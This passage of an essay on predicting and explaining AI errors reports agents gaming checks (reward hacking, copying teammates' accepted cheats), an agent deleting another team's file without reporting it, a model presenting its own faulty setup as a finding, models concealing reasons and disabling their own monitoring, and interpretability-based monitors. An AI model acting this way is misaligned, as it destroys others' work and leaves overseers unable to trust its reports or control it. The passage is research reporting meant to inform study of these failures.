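The better model has smaller errors and lower variance, but its ratio is nearly four times as high because its bias fell proportionally more than its variance. Someone who saw only the ratios might wrongly conclude that the model had become erratic. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have less error and more incoherence, and they regard this as useful because it lets them compare models of very different ability.

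For a single test that a model passes in a share p of its runs, the connection is exact:

total error = 1 − p

squared bias = (1 − p)²

variance = p × (1 − p)

error-incoherence = variance / total error = p

The ratio is the pass rate. Over many tests, it is an average of the pass rates, weighted most heavily towards the tests the model fails most often. Larger models improved fastest on the hardest questions, so some of the rise in incoherence on those questions could come from getting more of them right. This explanation is less plausible for the results on reasoning length. Models do worse on the questions they reason about longest, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose.

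The researchers' explanation for that rise is incomplete. They point out that random errors accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, but consistent errors accumulate faster. If every step adds a consistent error of 0.1 and an independent random error with a variance of 1, then after n steps the squared bias is 0.01 × n² and the variance is n. Variance makes up 99% of the total after one step, 50% after a hundred and 1% after ten thousand. Random errors must therefore grow in some other way in long tasks. For instance, one early choice might cause two attempts to diverge widely. The researchers say they did not investigate the mechanism.

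More broadly, they expect that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measurements support this only weakly. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias but no wrong goal. A model with a wrong goal might pursue it by a different method each time, and those differences would count as variance.

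The researchers divide bias into two parts, one from a model's failure to do what its training rewarded and the other from rewarding the wrong thing. They believe the second part was small in their tasks, which had clear right answers. Where developers do reward the wrong thing, they worry that the second part would come to dominate, because greater ability reduces all the other error. They also note that calculating the ratio requires a known right answer, which many practical tasks lack.

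Their experiments with repeated attempts are easier to apply. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size and the bias stayed the same, as expected from theory. So in the example above, averaging ten attempts removes two thirds of the better model's error but less than a fifth of the weaker model's.

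Repeating a question can also reveal errors. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong in a fifth of independent attempts, two attempts will disagree 32% of the time, and a majority vote of five will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If the model makes the same error every time, all five attempts will agree and repetition won't reveal the error. An agent, a model that takes actions by itself, may not be able to try again after a mistake such as deleting the wrong file, because later correct attempts won't restore the file.

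### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

The models in that experiment date from 2025, and leading models have improved a great deal since. People who choose between models mostly rely on benchmark scores, in effect predicting that the model with the higher score will fail less often at other tasks. The research group Epoch AI has tested this prediction on its own staff's work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work in November and graded the results by the standard for employees, which none of the models met. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

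An earlier round had a different result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the previous versions of the same two models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 166 and 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Nobody could have told from the index that two models with nearly equal scores would do equally well at real work in one round and that two others would not in the next.

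The size of the gap calls for some caution because the October round used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If all tasks count equally, a model that scores zero instead of full marks on one task loses about 9 points on its average. A difference of 17 points could therefore come from a few tasks that happen to suit one model.

An average can also hide useful differences. Lee breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that wanted a programmer would do better to compare the software engineering scores than the overall index. The 18 demand scales are based on the same idea.

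A separate benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, gives a different ranking of the new models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. The same model came well behind on Epoch's tasks. Both results may be accurate, since the jobs are different, but no single ranking can then predict which model will fail less at any job.

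Some failures followed a pattern. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. Models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run. When the researchers gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic, it crammed in too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. A manager who knew this pattern could reasonably give the data analysis to a model and leave design to a person.

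Other mistakes were harder to anticipate. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Starbuck had made the same kind of mistake with his miscalculated correlations. Astra's conclusion looked like a normal research result, so a reader would have had to examine how it set up the experiment to find the error. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had worried about such errors in far weaker models.

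Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Chart-making is not quite in the error-free range of easy tasks that the *Nature* study looked for in 2024, but bad charts are easy to spot and redo, so Epoch can tolerate occasional failures without predicting them.

### Cheating, alone and in company

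A model can also fail by taking a forbidden shortcut. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. In early December the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents do this. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the company ran each variant of a scenario five times. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

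Cheating rates varied widely between models, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The developer was a poor predictor of a model's cheating rate in Google's case, since two of its newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. The rates also did not follow the models' ranking in Epoch's test. Fable 5.2 did much better on that test than GPT-6.2 Astra but cheated about five times as often, in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

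These rates are averages over all 25 scenarios, so agents that behave very differently can have the same rate. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of the runs in every scenario has a rate of 0.8%, and so does one that cheats in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem with the second agent, and could foresee it only from the separate results for each scenario.

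Cheating also shows that scattered errors can be purposeful. If the right outcome is an honest run, the formula for a single test makes the error-incoherence equal to the share of honest runs. An agent that cheats once in a hundred runs of a scenario would score 99%, and Hägele and colleagues would class its failures with industrial accidents. Yet in that one run it may cheat deliberately, in the sense that every step serves to pass the check. The ratio depends only on how often the agent cheats, so it doesn't measure how purposeful each act of cheating is.

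Tests of single agents may also be a poor guide to how often agents fail when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

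The instructions also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any earlier cheats to copy. The cheating then carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

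Vaid learned this without examining the inside of any model. The experiments varied one condition at a time, such as the label on a teammate's cheat, so the results show causes and not just patterns. Someone who knows the results can predict that a team with one cheat in its record is at much greater risk than a team with none. They can also predict that labeling a cheat as rejected, a common precaution, will do little good, since most agents copied cheats with that label.

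People can make such predictions only about conditions that an experimenter thought to vary. A developer who had tested agents only one at a time would have seen a low rate of cheating and had no evidence that a teammate's example could change it.

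## Explaining a neural network's errors from its internal workings

Vaid's experiments showed which conditions make agents cheat, but not what happens inside an agent's network when it cheats. Interpretability researchers try to find the part of a network that produced an output, change that part, and see whether the output changes as they expected. When this works, people can explain an error made by a very complex model, contrary to premise 5 of the argument for simplicity.

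### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of an error should name a cause inside the network and predict what will happen when someone changes that cause. The repair of CESM2 came close to this standard, since removing the cap on ice crystals made the simulated ice age much less cold.

An explanation can sound right and still be wrong, as Starbuck learned from his two missing minus signs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. If an analyst checks 10,000 places in a dead brain and accepts a one-in-a-thousand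 risk of a false positive at each, about ten will look active by chance.

Popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their parameters are still random. Some of the methods Méloux and colleagues include test causes, so even a successful intervention needs a comparison. If changing one part of a network changes its answer, a researcher should check that an equally large change elsewhere doesn't have the same effect.

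### Features and neurons

A neuron in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, and passes on a number called its activation. Networks would be fairly easy to explain if each neuron stood for one thing, but early researchers found many that seemed to stand for several unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

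The usual explanation is superposition. According to this idea, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, adopt, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Suppose that two neurons must represent three concepts:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tea | −0.5 | −0.87 |

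To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's row and adds the results. When only a car is present, the sum is 1 for car and −0.5 for both cat and tea, so the network can get the right answer by ignoring negative sums. When a cat and a car appear together, the sum for each is only 0.5. When all three concepts appear, the activations cancel to zero, and so does every sum. The scheme therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once.

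An activation of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean a car or tea, so someone who studied that neuron alone couldn't tell which. The useful unit to study is the whole pattern of activations for one concept, which researchers call a feature.

### Tracing a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic look for features in a network by training a second network to imitate its neurons. The training penalises differences between the two networks' activity. It also penalises having many features active at once, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific.

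The imitation is far from perfect. For a small language model with 18 layers, the largest replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next piece of text as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers left out the easiest prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident.

To study one prompt, they add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these held fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up:

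influence of feature A on feature B = activation of A × strength of the connection

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 3 to that feature. A "capital" feature with an activation of 1 and a connection of strength 2 contributes another 2, for a total of 5. The researchers calculate these influences for all the active features and draw them as an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. They then remove the least important features. This typically keeps a tenth of the features and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explained, but tens of thousands of connections may remain.

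In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also included a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence because random damage to the network might have stopped it from answering "Austin", but would have been very unlikely to produce the capital of California.

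### Why the model invented an answer

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to explain a factual error. They asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, who wrote *microgpt*. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The researchers thought this a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for work in that field. They wanted to know why the model had guessed at all, since it often answers "I don't know" instead.

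| Question | Name familiar to the model? | Answer known? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Yes | Yes | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | No | No | Declines to answer |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | No | No | Declines to answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | No | Names someone else's paper |

The graphs suggested that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active in any conversation with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When a name is familiar, other features suppress this group and the model answers. This worked for Jordan because the model also had the answer, but Karpathy's name was familiar enough to partly suppress the refusal even though the model had no paper to give.

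The researchers tested this by both activating and suppressing the "known answer" features. Activating them in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The same change made it invent a paper by Batson, and the effect grew as they increased the activation. Suppressing the features in the question about Jordan sometimes led the model to give a hesitant answer, such as "Hypothetical". The most important test was on the question about Karpathy, where the model had made the error. When they suppressed the features strongly enough, it eventually declined to answer.

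By the standard above, this explains the error reasonably well, though incompletely. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. A very strong change may push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and its behaviour there may reveal little about the original error.

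The explanation still helps predict other errors. If familiarity suppresses the refusal, the model should invent answers most often about people whose names are common in its training data but whose work is not. It should also decline to answer questions about people with unfamiliar names even when it has the right information. Anyone could test both predictions by asking the model questions, without looking inside the network again.

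### How often circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is a subjective estimate for simple prompts and a model that is two years old, so it could be very different for a current agent's errors.

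Long tasks are particularly hard to explain because each graph explains only one token. The researchers say a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours. At one hour per graph, a 10,000-token answer would take about five years of full-time work. Investigators would normally need to study only the tokens where the answer went wrong, but they would first have to identify them.

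The method also does not explain how a model decides which earlier words to use, because it copies the attention patterns. In July 2025, Anthropic described a way to add attention to the graphs.

More worryingly, a graph can match a model's behaviour and still be wrong about how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small artificial network whose workings are fully known. Suppose a network calculates B from A, and then C from B. A replacement model could learn to predict C directly from A and give the right output every time. An investigator who relied on it would wrongly expect a change to B to have no effect on C. The penalty on active features can encourage this shortcut, because a route with fewer steps needs fewer features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where two versions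 of the method sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour.

Interventions on the original model can expose such mistakes, but some are better tests than others. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers held part of the network's activity fixed while changing a feature, which guaranteed some of the effects the graph predicted. They therefore relied most on changes in the model's final output.

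### How far to trust a model's own account

A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Asking for an explanation, or reading the reasoning the model writes before answering, would take much less work than examining the network, and Lindsey and colleagues compared some of these accounts with what they found inside. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and the two results combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

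That explanation was false, but there is no reason to regard it as a lie. The model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, and it learned the explanations from texts in which people describe their own methods.

In another case, the model gave a wrong answer and a false account of how it got there. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the result by hand as 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph contained no sign that it had. Instead, the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model always got 8, whatever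 the user suggested.

Anyone with access to the model could have shown that its written reasoning was unreliable just by changing the hint. The graph also showed how the model produced its false step.

Developers can also train a model to conceal its reasons. In one experiment, researchers gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the programs that score answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning those biases. Features related to the biases stood out inside the network. One was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of them when they removed the conversation format. The model often added an unwanted verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew the goal, so this was an easier test than finding an unknown one.

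The same model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. This answer came mostly from a direct tendency to suggest chocolate for any recipe. The hidden goal contributed only weakly, but suppressing its features changed the answer to vegetables. Similarly, in a vote of 51 to 49, removing any two of the majority's votes changes the result, but those two voters are not the main reason for it. Researchers who intervene on a model can therefore find a real cause of an error and still miss the largest one.

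Newer models may write down less of the reasoning behind their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for catching problems than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can expect to see at least some of a model's real reasoning when it needs written steps to solve a problem, but a model that doesn't need them could write almost anything.

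Self-reports can still be useful. Anthropic also reported evidence in October 2025 that language models can, to some extent, observe their own internal states. A model's account is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If a particular fact is given in the model's output as the deciding reason for its answer, the user can change that fact and ask again.

### Whether networks are as tangled as they seem

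Circuit tracing depends on a second network because researchers believed individual neurons were too confusing to study. Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for that belief, now thinks it was mostly mistaken. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that people can understand most neurons directly.

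Cammarata's first argument concerns InceptionV1, an image network in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that the uninterpretable neurons came from faults in InceptionV1's design. Under superposition, a smaller network should also mix more unrelated things together, because it has fewer neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron that responded to all cars, while a large network had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

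The second argument is that the apparently unrelated things a neuron detects are often connected. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". As training continued, it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two things at random.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models and methods, so the change partly reflects better tools. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the result depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the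 analyst includes.

Some of Cammarata's colleagues tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test. If a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand, a model that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage will give more than 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

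In a stronger test, the researchers switched off neurons, which makes the model predict text less well, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the descriptions. This recovered 73% of the recoverable loss. The result applies only to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from learned features, and used neurons to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In the cases it sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once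 about 1% of the time or less.

That 1% does not directly confirm Cammarata's estimate, because a neuron can contribute a single concept and still respond in unrelated situations. One of Shone and Dunlap's example neurons adds the name "John" for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and for one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Someone who listed the texts that activate this neuron might find its behavior incoherent, even though its output is quite simple.

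Their results on facts offer less hope of a short explanation, because they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so individual neurons may be interpretable even when no single one causes an error. Similarly, two cloud schemes jointly caused most of the climate model's excess warming. Cammarata may well be right that neurons are less tangled than researchers thought, but a list of what each neuron does doesn't yet explain how they interact.

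### Why Anthropic set aside a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely, by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey's December 2026 update says the team has moved towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company had more urgent questions. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what had led to those decisions.

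The team now studies the causes of such incidents and builds monitors that inspect a model's internal activity for problems that don't appear in its written output. Lindsey reports good progress with tools that translate this activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. A translation can be fluent and convincing but wrong, so it needs the same tests as any other explanation.

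Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving specific problems and measuring the results.

Partial knowledge of a network can be enough for this kind of work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous information about hacking, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

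OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misbehaviour (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Whether explanations must lose detail as models grow

Bonini's paradox implies that a person who wants to understand a larger model must accept a less complete account of it. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, offers one way to test this. The study switched off the least active neurons in 23 language models and measured how many each model needed to keep for every token if its average error was to rise by no more than 2.9%. As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons they needed went up:

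| Model family | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token, smallest and largest model | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of active neurons per token grew much more slowly than the parameter count, but in every model it was too large for a person to examine. At one label a second, someone would need about 79 hours to read the labels of the neurons active for a single token in the largest Gemma model, and about four hours in the smallest. An explanation short enough for a person to read must therefore leave out more as models grow, but it already leaves out nearly everything in a model that runs on a phone.

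People who investigate an error seldom need a complete explanation. They may want to know, for example, why the model named a paper instead of declining to, and most of the network's activity is the same in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues found that many features in a typical graph have obvious roles, such as registering that a prompt is about numbers. An investigator can leave these out and still predict what an intervention will do. The length of a useful explanation depends on how many causes made the difference, and that number need not increase with the size of the model. It may increase in practice, since larger models can do harder tasks in more ways, but counting active neurons cannot show whether it does.

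Explanations could even become more precise as networks grow. If Cammarata is right that a large network has separate neurons for different kinds of car, an investigator could find that it had confused two particular kinds. With a smaller network, the investigator could tell only that it had detected some car. AI agents can also read through far more neurons than a person can, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, but the person would then have to trust the agents' summary or test it with interventions.

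A summary that leaves out the wrong things is a greater danger than a long explanation. Tigges and colleagues and inneratom-ai both ignore the weakest activations, which have little effect on a model's average error. But errors are often unusual cases, in which weak activations may matter. The "known answer" features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to invent a paper by Karpathy were only weakly active compared with how active they were for Michael Jordan, so a method that kept only strong signals might have missed them.

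## Replacing opaque models with models people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people in medicine and criminal justice should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A readable model is simple enough for a person to work through from input to output. Rudin says that readable models are often just as accurate, so her case does not need premise 6 of the argument for simplicity, that explainable errors are preferable to fewer errors.

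### Rudin's case

Many methods explain an opaque model by training a second, simpler model to imitate it. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which those are. If it always agreed, they wouldn't need the original. This objection applies less to the experiments on network features described earlier, which test a cause inside the network without replacing the network with a simpler model.

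Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter model from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
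- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on the Florida data. The short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make errors. If they mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

This comparison is limited evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. It shows that 130 factors predicted no better than three, but it doesn't show that a readable model can match the best opaque one. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence for that. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it, but readable models were equally accurate on the data, and one won a prize.

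Finding a good short model takes more computation than its length suggests. CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it removes at least one error per hundred cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, so the algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking each one. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

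Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more accuracy by reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting those faults.

### Why a readable model may exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model.

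Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that noise enlarges the set of models with similar accuracy. Suppose a complex model always picks the likelier of two outcomes, while a simple one picks the less likely outcome in 10% of cases. If the inputs settle the outcome completely, the complex model is right 100% of the time and the simple one 90%. If noise means that the likelier outcome happens only 60% of the time, their accuracies fall to 60% and 58%, and the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to two. A test on 1,000 cases measures each accuracy with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could easily fail to show which model is better.

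A gap of two percentage points still means 20,000 extra mistakes in a million decisions. So whether the models are "about equally good" depends on how large a gap people will accept, and a bank and a hospital might reasonably accept different ones.

Having many good models guarantees a readable one only under a further assumption. The proof in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it. If the Rashomon set has room for four complex models far enough apart to have different simple neighbours, it contains at least four simple models. The assumption is plausible for a curve that relates age to risk, because a few steps can approximate the curve. Nobody has shown that it holds for a model that translates French. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) acknowledges that it is generally hard to prove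 that a readable model exists for a particular data set.

### Tables, images and language

Rudin makes her strongest claims about tables of meaningful variables, such as age, income or blood pressure. Recent comparisons mostly support these claims. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) finds that explainable boosting machines, which add up a score from one graph per variable, are competitive with random forests and XGBoost, two leading methods that combine many decision trees. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be readable, which matched XGBoost on two data sets and did slightly worse on another.

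However, XGBoost may no longer be the right standard. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on a wide range of tables, now often outperforms the older methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 data sets. Both models are opaque, so this doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using a readable model, and some of the data sets may contain little noise. But if readable models only match XGBoost, they may now be a few points behind the best opaque model on many tables.

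For photographs, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. They are only partly readable, though. A person can see which two heads the network matched but not why they counted as similar, because an ordinary neural network still does the matching.

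Rudin's evidence applies less directly to language. She counts both vision and language as problems with little noise, where complex networks dominate and the Rashomon effect may be weaker. No readable model comes close to a current language model at writing or programming.

Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems more useful, because the reports would show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model for each task, which general arguments can't establish.

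### The pneumonia model

Even if two models are equally accurate, the readable one may expose a mistake that testing misses. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a well-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried.

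Another model in the project consisted of rules that anyone could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

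Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on the records predicts 5%. The prediction looks perfect when researchers test it on other patients from the same records, because 5% of those with asthma died. A model that predicted 20% would look worse, with an expected squared error of 0.070 instead of 0.048, although it would be safer for deciding whom to admit. Adding more patients from the same hospitals would only make the researchers more confident in the dangerous model. To discover the error, they would need records of asthma patients whom doctors had sent home, and it would be unethical to send patients home to create such records.

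This is a distribution shift that the model itself would cause, because doctors who followed its predictions would treat the same patients differently.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma variable. But they didn't know what other similar patterns the networks had learned, so they rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method that gives each variable a single weight.

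Caruana and colleagues later returned to records of 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible readable model:

log-odds of death = baseline + one graph for each variable + one graph for each of ten pairs of variables

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. The age graph adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old, which raises the chance to about 14% if everything else is average. A doctor can check each graph separately and remove or redraw one without retraining the model.

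The researchers scored each model by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Score on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Readable model with graphs | 0.858 |

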